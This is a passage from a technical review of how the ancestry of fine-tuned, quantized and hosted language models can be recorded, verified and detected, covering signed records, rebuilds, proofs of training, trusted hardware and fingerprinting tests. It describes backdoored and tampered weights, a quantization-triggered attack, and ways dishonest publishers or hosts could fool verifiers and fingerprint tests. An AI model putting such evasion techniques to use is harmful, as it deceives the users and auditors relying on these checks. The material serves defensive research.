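| Radanliev and colleagues | The analysis pipeline | Simulated and replayed research workflows | 47 milliseconds to check a bill's format; 2.3 seconds to look up vulnerabilities | Tested prototype |
| Sharif | The model's provider | Nothing reported | None reported | Individual draft |

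The timings are for different tasks, so they don't show which design is fastest. They do suggest that producing and checking records takes little time compared with training. Getting A, B and C to use compatible records will probably be harder.

Other researchers have proposed storing the records on a blockchain. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews designs that arrange the hashes of data, code, settings and weights in a Merkle structure and put the root hash in a shared ledger. Like Sigstore's log, the ledger makes it harder to rewrite a record later, but it doesn't prevent someone from entering a false statement in the first place.

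### When an ancestor turns out to be defective

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in Larch a year after its release. A's signature on Larch remains valid because A did sign those files, and B's and C's attestations also remain valid. Somebody therefore has to publish a separate notice that identifies Larch by its hash and describes the problem. Revoking A's signing key would be the wrong remedy because it would also cast doubt on A's good models, and with Sigstore there is no lasting key to revoke.

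A verifier can then also look up each hash in the list of notices before accepting it. D's customers would trace C's file to Larch and know that the file needed testing. This works for private models too, as long as their owners have kept the records.

A would find it harder to list every derivative, because each record refers to a model's parent and not to its derivatives. Somebody would have to collect the records and index them by parent. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that ordinary bills of materials already allow this kind of search for vulnerable components. A public index of models would miss any derivative whose maker had not published a record.

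The number of suspect models depends on where the defect was introduced. If IBM's Granite 3.1 had a backdoor, all 146 derivatives that Laufer and colleagues traced would need testing. If one of its direct fine-tunes had introduced the backdoor, only that model and any descendants would. In either case, the graph shows which models to test but not whether they are affected. Fine-tuning might have removed the backdoor from Larch-Contracts or left it intact, and rounding to 4 bits might have changed how it behaved.

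Software companies already have formats for such notices. As Radanliev and colleagues explain, the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) standardises advisories about a flaw and its remedy, while a VEX statement records whether the flaw affects a particular product. A could issue an advisory about Larch, and B could then test Larch-Contracts and issue a VEX statement for it.

Their own software matched 181 known vulnerabilities to 6,520 components in 17 research workflows. In a comparison with existing scanners, 96.2% of its matches were correct and it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities. But the vulnerabilities were flaws in ordinary software, listed in public databases. To find Larch in the same way, a company would need a database that lists defective models by hash.

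A notice needs a signature too, or a competitor could falsely report a backdoor in Larch. The verifier's policy therefore has to specify whose notices to accept. Saved results can also become outdated. If D relies on a signed summary saying that C's file passed on Monday, the summary will still verify on Tuesday, after the notice about Larch has come out. Atlas also saves results, which cut verification time by up to half in preliminary tests, but it has to discard any that a notice affects.

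Most of the designs barely address recall. Safronov and colleagues leave the recall of compromised datasets and code to future work. Sharif provides a signed revocation notice, but only for the keys that sign a model's answers. If Larch had a backdoor, those keys would still be valid, and D could keep signing a defective model's answers.

If a thief steals B's long-lived key, verifiers should reject any records signed with it after the theft. If B lied about its process, verifiers should stop accepting B as a signer in step 5, though someone has to discover the lie first.

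### A false parent passes every check

As in a bill of materials, B can name Larch as the parent even if it started from a rival's model. The procedure still reports a complete chain to a trusted root because it never compares the weights of Larch-Contracts with those of Larch.

B can also leave out a dependency. If B merged Larch with a second model and named only Larch, the chain would still look complete. SLSA version 1.0 does not require a complete list of dependencies.

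Such errors also misdirect recalls. If the rival's model has a backdoor, the notice about it won't reach Larch-Contracts. A notice about Larch will, so B's customers will spend time looking for a defect their model couldn't have inherited.

Spoczynski and colleagues list misdeclared dependencies among the threats to Atlas, and Sharif's draft covers false claims about which model somebody quantized. Lying is harder if a platform signs the record, because the platform hashes the file that B actually supplies. But if B can run its own code there, it could hide the rival's weights among the training data and swap them in after the platform has recorded Larch. *AIBoMGen*'s fixed procedure is meant to prevent this. The customer must then trust the platform instead of B, and even SLSA's level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the platform.

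A complete chain therefore shows that named parties have made claims that agree with one another. To check whether B's claim is true, somebody has to repeat the fine-tuning, examine the weights, or have good evidence from the machine that ran the fine-tuning.

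## Can anyone check that a derivative was made from the model it names?

Quantization is the easiest change to check because it involves no training. Volunteer C's program rounded B's weights by fixed rules, so anyone with the same weights and program should be able to repeat the work and compare hashes. This is called re-derivation, and it already works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, rebuild to exactly the same bytes. They asked how many quantized models would pass a similar test.

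### Rebuilding quantized models

They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file from each, they looked for the four things that a rebuilder would need:

- the unquantized weights
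- the version of the quantizing program
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one (it records which weights matter most on sample text, so that the program can round those more carefully)
- the environment, meaning the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information to check that a derivative was made from the model it names. GGUF has no field for the environment in which a file was made, so a file could be checked only if its model card described that environment. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler or processor.

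Liu and Tsai found that the weights and calibration file were obtainable for 148 repositories, or 75%. This figure is generous because they accepted the public weights of whichever base model a repository named. If C had named Larch as the base model, C's repository would count, although nobody could get C's file by quantizing Larch. When Liu and Tsai required the repository itself to contain unquantized weights, only 111 passed.

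The zero reflects only what publishers write down, and a rebuilder can sometimes guess the rest. Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories of Qwen models, each with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, and five on arm64, the kind in recent Macs.

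One missing setting was the recipe, which is the format used to store each part of a model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify the recipe, because the publisher had stored some parts of the models at higher precision. A rebuilder can copy the recipe from the file's header, which lists each part's format. Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 published versions of the smallest model with the recipe and none without it. The other missing setting controls how the processor rounds.

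The 4-bit file that failed on x86 came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors its code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but did not find the one the publisher used. The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless because the weights are equal. The files differ only because arm64 and x86 processors write different codes for blocks that contain only zeros.

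### Why floating-point settings change the bytes

A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.12 × 1.12 − 1.25. The exact product is 1.2544. Rounding the product to 1.25 before subtracting gives 0, while doing both operations at once and rounding only at the end gives 0.0044. Combining the operations this way is called floating-point contraction, and some compilers do it by default where the processor supports it.

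The quantizer tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one it keeps, and the new scale changes the codes of the weights in that block.

Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Apple arm64 machine and a Linux x86 machine. The two machines' outputs differed in three of the four formats with default settings, but matched in all four with contraction turned off. Turning it off worsened a standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. Each machine produced the same output in all ten repeats, so a publisher who works on one machine would never notice the problem. A proposal to make llama.cpp turn contraction off by default was still open in September 2026.

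The calibration file is harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and the same model, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The differences were tiny, but they changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of data). C therefore has to publish the original calibration file, or at least give it to whoever does the check.

### What a match leaves open

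C's signatures would verify even on a sabotaged file, so only a repeat of the rounding can show that C's file follows from B's.

Liu and Tsai recommend accepting a rebuilt file only if it matches exactly. Rebuilds on different machines can differ slightly even without tampering, so they tested whether a near match would be enough, using a 1.5-billion-weight model. These differences affected about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by very little, while random tampering changed each weight by more. But a verifier who has to allow for several possible environments would miss up to about 2 million small, randomly placed edits. Fewer edits can do harm if an attacker chooses them well. By changing only the numbers that represent one word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the edits passed all their statistical tests.

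An exact match shows that C did not tamper with the rounding, but it does not show that B's weights are safe. An attack called Mind the Gap produces weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once quantized. If B used this attack, C could quantize the model honestly and every rebuild would match. C could also choose a harmful calibration file, and a rebuild from that file would match too.

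Most of D's customers won't want to rebuild anything. Under Liu and Tsai's proposal, C would sign a list of all the inputs, and independent rebuilders, the verifiers missing so far from the Larch example, would publish signed results in a transparency log. The same approach should work for merges, since merging software does arithmetic on existing weights without training, though its rounding settings may also matter.

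### How many random checks are enough?

A verifier could save work by rebuilding only a random sample of the file. Suppose the file has N blocks, somebody has altered m of them, and the verifier rebuilds k blocks at random. Each check misses the tampering with probability 1 − m/N. The chance that at least one check finds it is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

A verifier needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of detection if 1% of the blocks are bad, and 2,995 if 0.1% are bad. The formula allows the same block to be drawn twice. A verifier who avoids repeats has a slightly higher chance of detection, but the difference hardly matters when the file has millions of blocks.

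The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad blocks, so widespread tampering takes few checks to detect and a careful attack takes very many. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, Liu and Tsai calculate that about 810,000 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The verifier must also confirm that the source blocks are authentic. With an ordinary hash of the whole file, that means downloading all 14 GB of source weights, so the verifier may as well rebuild everything.

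### Why fine-tuning is harder to repeat

To repeat company B's fine-tuning, an outsider would need contracts that are probably confidential, a record of every random choice the software made, and the money to train again.

Even B might not get the same file twice. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and rounding can make the totals differ slightly. In quantization, such a difference stays in one block, but in training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences spread. Two honestly performed runs can end with different values for nearly all the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also describes training as long-running, stateful and often randomized, and as much harder to prove than inference, the use of a finished model.

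Researchers have tried three ways around this. B can keep records that let someone repeat small parts of the training run, produce a mathematical proof of each step, or train on hardware that reports what it did.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Proof-of-learning, from 2021, takes the record-keeping approach. B saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training, and records which contracts it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't require an exact match, so somebody has to decide how large a difference to allow.

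*SciCheck* (2026) is a recent version. The trainer divides the run into segments, hashes the checkpoints and records the combined hash of each epoch (one pass through the data) on a public ledger. After that, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. The draw might use the hash of the ledger's next block, which the trainer can't predict. The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others. This saves a lot of space, because each full checkpoint of Larch would take up about 70 GB if B used a common type of optimizer that stores two extra 32-bit numbers per weight.

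Suppose B really started from a rival's model with the same architecture as Larch. B can save Larch as the first checkpoint, which will match A's signature. The weights then have to jump from Larch's values to the rival's somewhere in the record. If the jump is in one of 1,000 segments, checking 299 at random has only about a 30% chance of finding it.

The verifier could also repeat the segments in which the weights changed most. B's best response would be to spread the jump over hundreds of segments, so that each contains a small false step. Random checks are good at finding false steps when there are that many, but only if each one is larger than the rounding error the verifier allows.

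Similar attacks are well known. *PoLO* (2025) lists forged training histories, interpolation between checkpoints, forged data, and attacks that exploit verifiers checking only some steps. It proposes embedding a chain of watermarks in successive checkpoints instead of replaying training. A 2023 paper was titled "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think", and work on understanding and improving the security of such proofs was still under way in a 2025 paper cited by *OVIG* (2026).

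### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of occasional checkpoints. Their software stores a fingerprint of the model before and after each update, along with a hash of the data. It links these records in a signed chain and repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. It makes each fingerprint by multiplying every weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the result. An attacker who changes only a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and changing many weights makes the attack easier to catch in other ways.

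The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest runs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has briefly memorised its latest training data, could not reliably detect additions.

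The spot-check formula applies here too. If the software repeats 1% of the updates, it has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 299 of them, but a single false update has a 99% chance of going unchecked. Poisoning usually needs many updates, whereas swapping in a rival's model might need only one. A verifier worried about ancestry should therefore also inspect unusually large changes.

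The verifier must know the model's initial state, which for B would be Larch. The method therefore suits fine-tuning, although its main performance tests involved training models from scratch.

Its weakest assumption is that the trainer can't easily copy or alter the program that signs the records. In the fast version, this program runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma rely on obscuring its code to protect it. If B extracted the signing code, it could write whatever records it liked. The version in their security proofs would replace the obscured program with a cryptographic proof.

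### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. B could prove that it started from Larch and trained an adapter on a particular set of contracts, without showing anyone the contracts.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work for neural networks. B first commits to the weights and data by publishing a short value that fixes them without revealing them. B then expresses the training step as a large set of equations. Many of these set a long sum equal to a certain value, because multiplying matrices consists mostly of adding up products. Checking such a sum directly would take too long, so the verifier sends B a series of random challenges, each of which halves the problem. A sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds. To pass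 off a false total, B would have to guess the challenges, which is practically impossible because each comes from an enormous range of numbers. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, B proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

Early systems for proving training handled only small models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. A 2023 system for logistic regression, a much simpler method, needed 600 seconds for a model with about a thousand weights.

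*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion weights by proving only the training of adapters, which leaves the base model fixed. On one A100, a data-centre GPU, proving a training step with a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model. Producing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped develop zkLoRA, put the proving time at roughly a thousand times that of the step itself.

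Suppose B trained an adapter on 10,000 contracts, one per step. At these speeds, the proofs would take one GPU 14 to 29 days. For a model of Larch's size, the commitments took 232 seconds, so repeating all of them at every step would add 27 days. B could presumably reuse the commitments to Larch's fixed weights and divide the rest among several GPUs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. At 16.8 seconds per step, B's 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The system combines the proofs into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. But Xia and colleagues list the base model's size as not reported, so it's unclear how much of the speedup comes from a better method.

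These systems would still not cover Larch-Contracts as B made it, because B changed the whole model instead of only training an adapter. The provers also first convert the weights to whole numbers or to a fixed number of decimal places. Larch's weights are public, so anyone could repeat the conversion and check that B's commitment matches the file A signed. But B would have to publish the adapter produced by the proved calculation, because one trained with ordinary GPU arithmetic would differ slightly.

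*zkLLMPoT* proves a model's score, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model did on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up timings for separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

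B could use such a proof to support its score of 81% without showing anyone the model. B could also prove that Larch-Contracts reads contracts better than Larch does. That wouldn't show that Larch-Contracts was derived from Larch, since a rival's model might also read contracts better than Larch. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

### Training on trusted hardware

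A trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of hardware that Atlas uses, avoids most of these drawbacks. It would sign a statement listing the hashes of Larch, the contracts, B's training software and the finished model. The verifier would then check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones. Because the verifier wouldn't repeat any training, random differences between runs wouldn't matter, and the contracts could stay private.

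Spoczynski and colleagues cite an experiment in which two kinds of Intel TEE added less than 10% overhead to fine-tuning models such as Llama 2. This is far less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs add. The approach would also work for full fine-tuning if the TEE has enough memory and computing power.

The statement is only as trustworthy as the hardware and the software it names. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. It doesn't defend against physical attacks, or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Researchers have studied both extensively. B has a motive to lie and may own the machine, so physical attacks are a serious gap. If B rented the machine from a cloud provider, it would probably need that provider's help to carry one out. A TEE also can't verify that the approved software does what its users think it does, so somebody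 has to inspect the software.

| Evidence | What it could show about ancestry | Largest test | Reported cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation (Liu and Tsai) | C's file is the exact result of rounding the source | 7 billion weights | Repeating the quantization | Complete settings and calibration file |
| Record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | Training started from a known state and followed the declared steps | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | A signing program that the trainer can't extract |
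| Proof of each step (Liao and colleagues) | An adapter came from training on a particular base model | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step, plus commitments | Cryptography, and a commitment to the right base model |
| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | Nothing | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, estimated | Cryptography |
| TEE (cited by Spoczynski and colleagues) | Approved software made this file from these inputs | Models such as Llama 2 | Under 10% | The hardware and its maker |

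All of these checks on B's fine-tuning require B's cooperation, and most have to start before training does. If B kept no records and used ordinary hardware, it can't produce the evidence afterwards, so an outsider would have to look for signs of ancestry in the finished model.

### Checking a model behind a service

Host D's customers have no file to hash, so they couldn't tell whether C's file had produced their answers, even if its record were perfect.

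A customer or a testing company can compare behaviour by downloading C's file and sending the same prompt many times to this copy and to D's service. Suppose the copy starts its summary with "The seller" 70% of the time and D's service does so 55% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 tests with 100 answers from each, and about once in 100,000 tests with 400 answers from each. In the Qwen tests mentioned earlier, 72 queries could be enough with a suitable prompt.

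A difference doesn't prove that D swapped the model, because D might have added hidden instructions, changed how the software picks each word, or made a mistake. A dishonest host can also pass the test by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the right model.

A model's developer can make such comparisons easier. Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory behind the open-weight Kimi models, has a vendor verifier that compares other companies' Kimi services with its own. It mainly tests tool calls, the structured requests through which a model asks other software to do something. A host can do badly because it has the wrong weights or because its software is faulty. The test is useful to customers who depend on tool calls because it can detect either problem, but a poor result can't show which file the host is running. Customers also have to accept Moonshot's service as the standard,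 and Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests.

If D cooperates, it can supply evidence along with the answer. In one method, the host sends a compact hash of the values the model calculates while producing an answer. Anyone with the same weights can recompute these values and check whether they match. According to Liu and Tsai, this can reveal a change of model, precision or prompt. Xia and colleagues describe such fingerprints as low-overhead but statistical, which leaves some room for error. In another method, several hosts run the same request and any disagreement is settled by finding the step where their calculations diverged. This works if at least one host is honest, but D's customers would have to pay for the extra runs.

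Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger evidence about each answer. Xia and colleagues list a system that took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Another proved whole answers from GPT-2, a much smaller model, at 174 tokens a minute. By far the fastest entry in their table is a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight Gemma model on one GPU. If the claim is accurate, proofs could be practical for some services. But it comes from the company's blog and wasn't peer reviewed, and the systems in the table use different security levels and settings. The customer would also need to know that the model in the proof is C's file, so C would have to publish a matching commitment.

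D could instead run the model in a TEE. Before sending a contract, the customer's software would request a signed statement of what was running and compare the model's hash with C's. The statement should also cover the surrounding software and any hidden instructions, because they affect the answers. The encrypted connection must end inside the same TEE, or each answer must carry a signature from it. Otherwise, D could show customers a statement from one machine and answer them from another.

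## Can ancestry be detected when the record is missing or false?

If company B kept no training records, or named the wrong parent, outsiders can still examine the finished model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than the original training did, so a derivative keeps traces of its parent. Some tests check for these traces in the weights or in the activations, which are the values a model calculates internally. Others compare two models' answers. A third kind is designed to detect a mark that the base model's maker planted before release.

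### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which do small calculations in parallel. Their order doesn't affect the model's answers, so it is an accident of the random starting weights. There is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two models trained separately, but a fine-tune inherits its parent's order.

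The test measures how similar each unit in a layer of one model is to every unit in the same layer of the other. It then finds the best one-to-one pairing and calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the units' positions in the two models. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical. Under the null hypothesis, the two sets of weights are independent and every order is equally likely.

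Suppose a layer of Larch had only five units, and the best pairing matched them, in order, to units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of Larch-Contracts. Two units are each one position out, so the squared differences add up to 2:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9

Five units can appear in 120 orders. Only five of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.9: the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the models are unrelated, is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04. A perfect match would have a p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008. Real layers are much larger (Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units in each), so even a partial match can be practically impossible by chance. Zhu and colleagues also combine the p-values from all the layers.

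Researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. For the listed pairs involving Llama 2, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

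The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so treating p-values below 0.05 as evidence of kinship will wrongly link 5% of unrelated pairs. This holds regardless of the models' training data, as long as the training method treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and applied four tests at four stages. One of the 16 results was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

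The simple version fails if somebody deliberately reorders the units after fine-tuning. A second version compares two sets of activations in each layer that a reordering should change in the same way. It can also compare models of different sizes. Unlike for the simple version, Zhu and colleagues have no proof that its output is a true p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

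### False alarms with many candidates

An investigator who doesn't know a model's parent has to compare it with many candidates, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among n unrelated candidates is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Unrelated candidates | Chance of at least one false alarm | Threshold that keeps this at or below 5% |
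|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 37 | 85% | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. A perfect match of five units would be significant if Larch were the only candidate, but not if it were one of 37. The p-values Zhu and colleagues found would remain significant even if a model were compared with every model on Hugging Face.

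The row for 37 candidates refers to modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, which has 37 foundation models in its reference database. For a 7-billion-weight model, it samples 100 to 300 MB instead of downloading about 15 GB. It combines four kinds of weight comparison to estimate the probability that two models are related. It reports a positive match only at 0.9 or above and calls the evidence suggestive between 0.5 and 0.9. In a test on 13 derivatives whose publishers had documented the parent models, it ranked the right parent first every time and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons.

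With only 107 comparisons, the test could easily produce no errors even if the true false-alarm rate were 1%. At that rate, a scan of all 37 candidates would wrongly link nearly a third of unrelated models to at least one of them. Bin Adil and Aamir say much the same about their perfect score, and warn that their probabilities are less reliable than their rankings because they calibrated the probabilities on synthetic models.

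### Comparing answers

Host D's customers have no weights to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. The test gives two models the same short, random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. It avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, since nearly any model would complete those the same way.

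Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the method uses control models to measure how often this happens. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control. Suppose Larch-Contracts agrees with Larch on 48% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. A z-test comparing the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09 with 1,000 prompts and 0.01 with 3,000.

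When there are several possible parents, the tester picks the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, the tester reports no parent. Otherwise, the tester compares the top model with every other model, using the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/m, the next no more than 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester names the top model as the parent only if every comparison meets its threshold.

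Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on two collections containing over 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. Up to 10% of the named parents were therefore wrong, although the statistical correction was meant to keep false alarms at 5%. The correction covers only chance differences in agreement, but two medical models trained on similar texts may really be alike without either descending from the other.

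Using more prompts revealed more true relationships but also more resemblances unrelated to ancestry, and the share of correct accusations fell. With only four randomly chosen controls, that share dropped to 55% for the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% for the more varied collection. When the investigator already had a particular parent in mind, as somebody checking B's claim about Larch would, nearly 100% of the relationships the tester reported were real, but it missed about as many real ones as before.

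Raw similarity between models' answers is poor evidence of ancestry without such a baseline. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that separately trained models can behave more alike than a parent and its derivative.

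Their own test instead uses the order of the training data. On average, models assign slightly higher probability to examples they were trained on recently than to earlier ones, and fine-tuning doesn't erase the pattern. If lab A shuffled Larch's training data and recorded the order, it can measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each example and correlate that with the example's position. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of A's training run, and the p-value is exact because the order was random. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.

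A could use this method on D's service if D reveals each token's probability or A can estimate it from repeated answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text alone, without access to the model. In one version, a few hundred tokens can be enough, but A has to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data reshuffled. Another version requires several hundred thousand tokens but no retraining.

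*Stemma* (2026) uses the source model's token probabilities to choose its test queries and needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model.

### Looking for a planted mark

The maker of a base model can prepare for disputes by teaching the model a secret behaviour before release. In the older method, the model learns to answer a few strange questions with strange, preset replies. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, instead plant a faint statistical pattern in everything the model writes on one topic or in one language (they used French).

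A secret key sorts possible tokens into green and red at each point in the text, and the model learns to use green ones more often when it writes French. To test a service, the owner sends 1,000 French questions, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens, which costs about $0.20. The null hypothesis is that an unmarked model wrote the text. If half of all tokens are green by chance, 200,000 tokens of unmarked text should be very close to 50% green. A share of 51% would be almost nine standard deviations too high, ignoring a correction the method makes for repeated text.

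Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tried 30 ways of altering or disguising them, including fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and translating the answers. They detected the mark in all five attempts for every model and alteration, and never in the three unmarked originals. Three originals are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate, so the evidence that false alarms are rare comes mainly from statistical theory. The two older methods they tested for comparison often failed after fine-tuning or heavy pruning.

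Older marks can also appear by accident. *CTCC* (2025) reports that two earlier methods triggered on 2.4% and up to 10% of inputs that should not have activated them. An owner can reduce false accusations by requiring several correct answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the owner asks M secret questions and declares a match only if at least m answers are right. An unmarked model with a 10% chance of getting each answer right would get at least five out of ten only about once in 600 tests, assuming the answers are independent.

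A planted mark can't help with models that are already public. Someone could also mark a copy of another company's model and claim to have made it. Gloaguen and colleagues expect a court to want more evidence, such as training data records, computing logs or electricity bills. A signed release would also help. If A signed Larch together with a hash of its secret key, a thief who marked a copy later could not produce a signature as early as A's.

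### What the traces survive

The results for Llemma show that weight tests can still work after a lot of further training, but they have limits. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) argues that extensive continued training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, can change weights enough to weaken such tests. It proposes comparing the paths of models' internal calculations instead. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which uses patterns in the weight matrices, likewise finds that existing approaches can fail to distinguish models in many cases. Both papers promote a new method, which creates an incentive to stress the faults of older ones.

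Pruning a model doesn't necessarily hide its parent. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model had probably gone into the smaller one. But ModelDNA can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers, so it found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48.

Bin Adil and Aamir could recover the proportions used in some merges because a merged model's weights are nearly a mixture of its parents' weights in those proportions. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. If B had secretly merged Larch with a second model, this method might expose the merge, but only if the second model was on the list of candidates. In one case, the list included grandparents but not the true parent, and the method attributed 44% of the model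 to one grandparent.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, usually doesn't hide the model's ancestry. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to its original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. At such low precision, though, modelDNA can't distinguish a quantized copy from a light fine-tune.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to every weight-based method, and Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. If a rival's chatbot drafted B's practice contracts, the two models' answers might be similar, but so might those of any two models trained on the same contracts.

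Detection is least certain when someone deliberately disguises a model's ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeat fingerprints previously thought robust, and say their tool cannot handle someone willing to do large-scale retraining. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against people who know about it and try to evade it, and *Stemma* assumes that nobody filters its queries or alters the replies. A host who knew that A's mark was in French could refuse to answer in French, but would lose its French customers. Tests based on activations have weak points too. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern behind its refusals of harmful requests. This pattern survives fine-tuning and merging but is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead measures how a model's attention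 shifts between paired prompts.

The high success rates therefore apply mostly to models whose publishers weren't trying to hide anything. A clear match is strong evidence that two models are related, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that they aren't, especially if the publisher had a reason to disguise the model.

### Parent, child or sibling?

Suppose Larch and a rival's model are both fine-tunes of the same older model. B builds Larch-Contracts from the rival's model but names Larch as the parent. The test by Zhu and colleagues will correctly find that Larch-Contracts and Larch are related, so B's false claim will appear to pass. The test would expose B only if the rival's model had a separate origin from Larch.

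| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Hidden units in the same order | Kinship, because parents, children and siblings all share a random start |
| Similar answers | Kinship at most, because agreement is the same in both directions |
| Memory of the training order | Dependence on that training run |
| A planted mark | Descent from the marked release, but not through which models |

The last two can show which model descends from the other because they depend on a particular event. A model finished before A shuffled its data can't reflect the order of the shuffle. The exception is when A publishes the order, because somebody could then train a new model on the same data in the same sequence.

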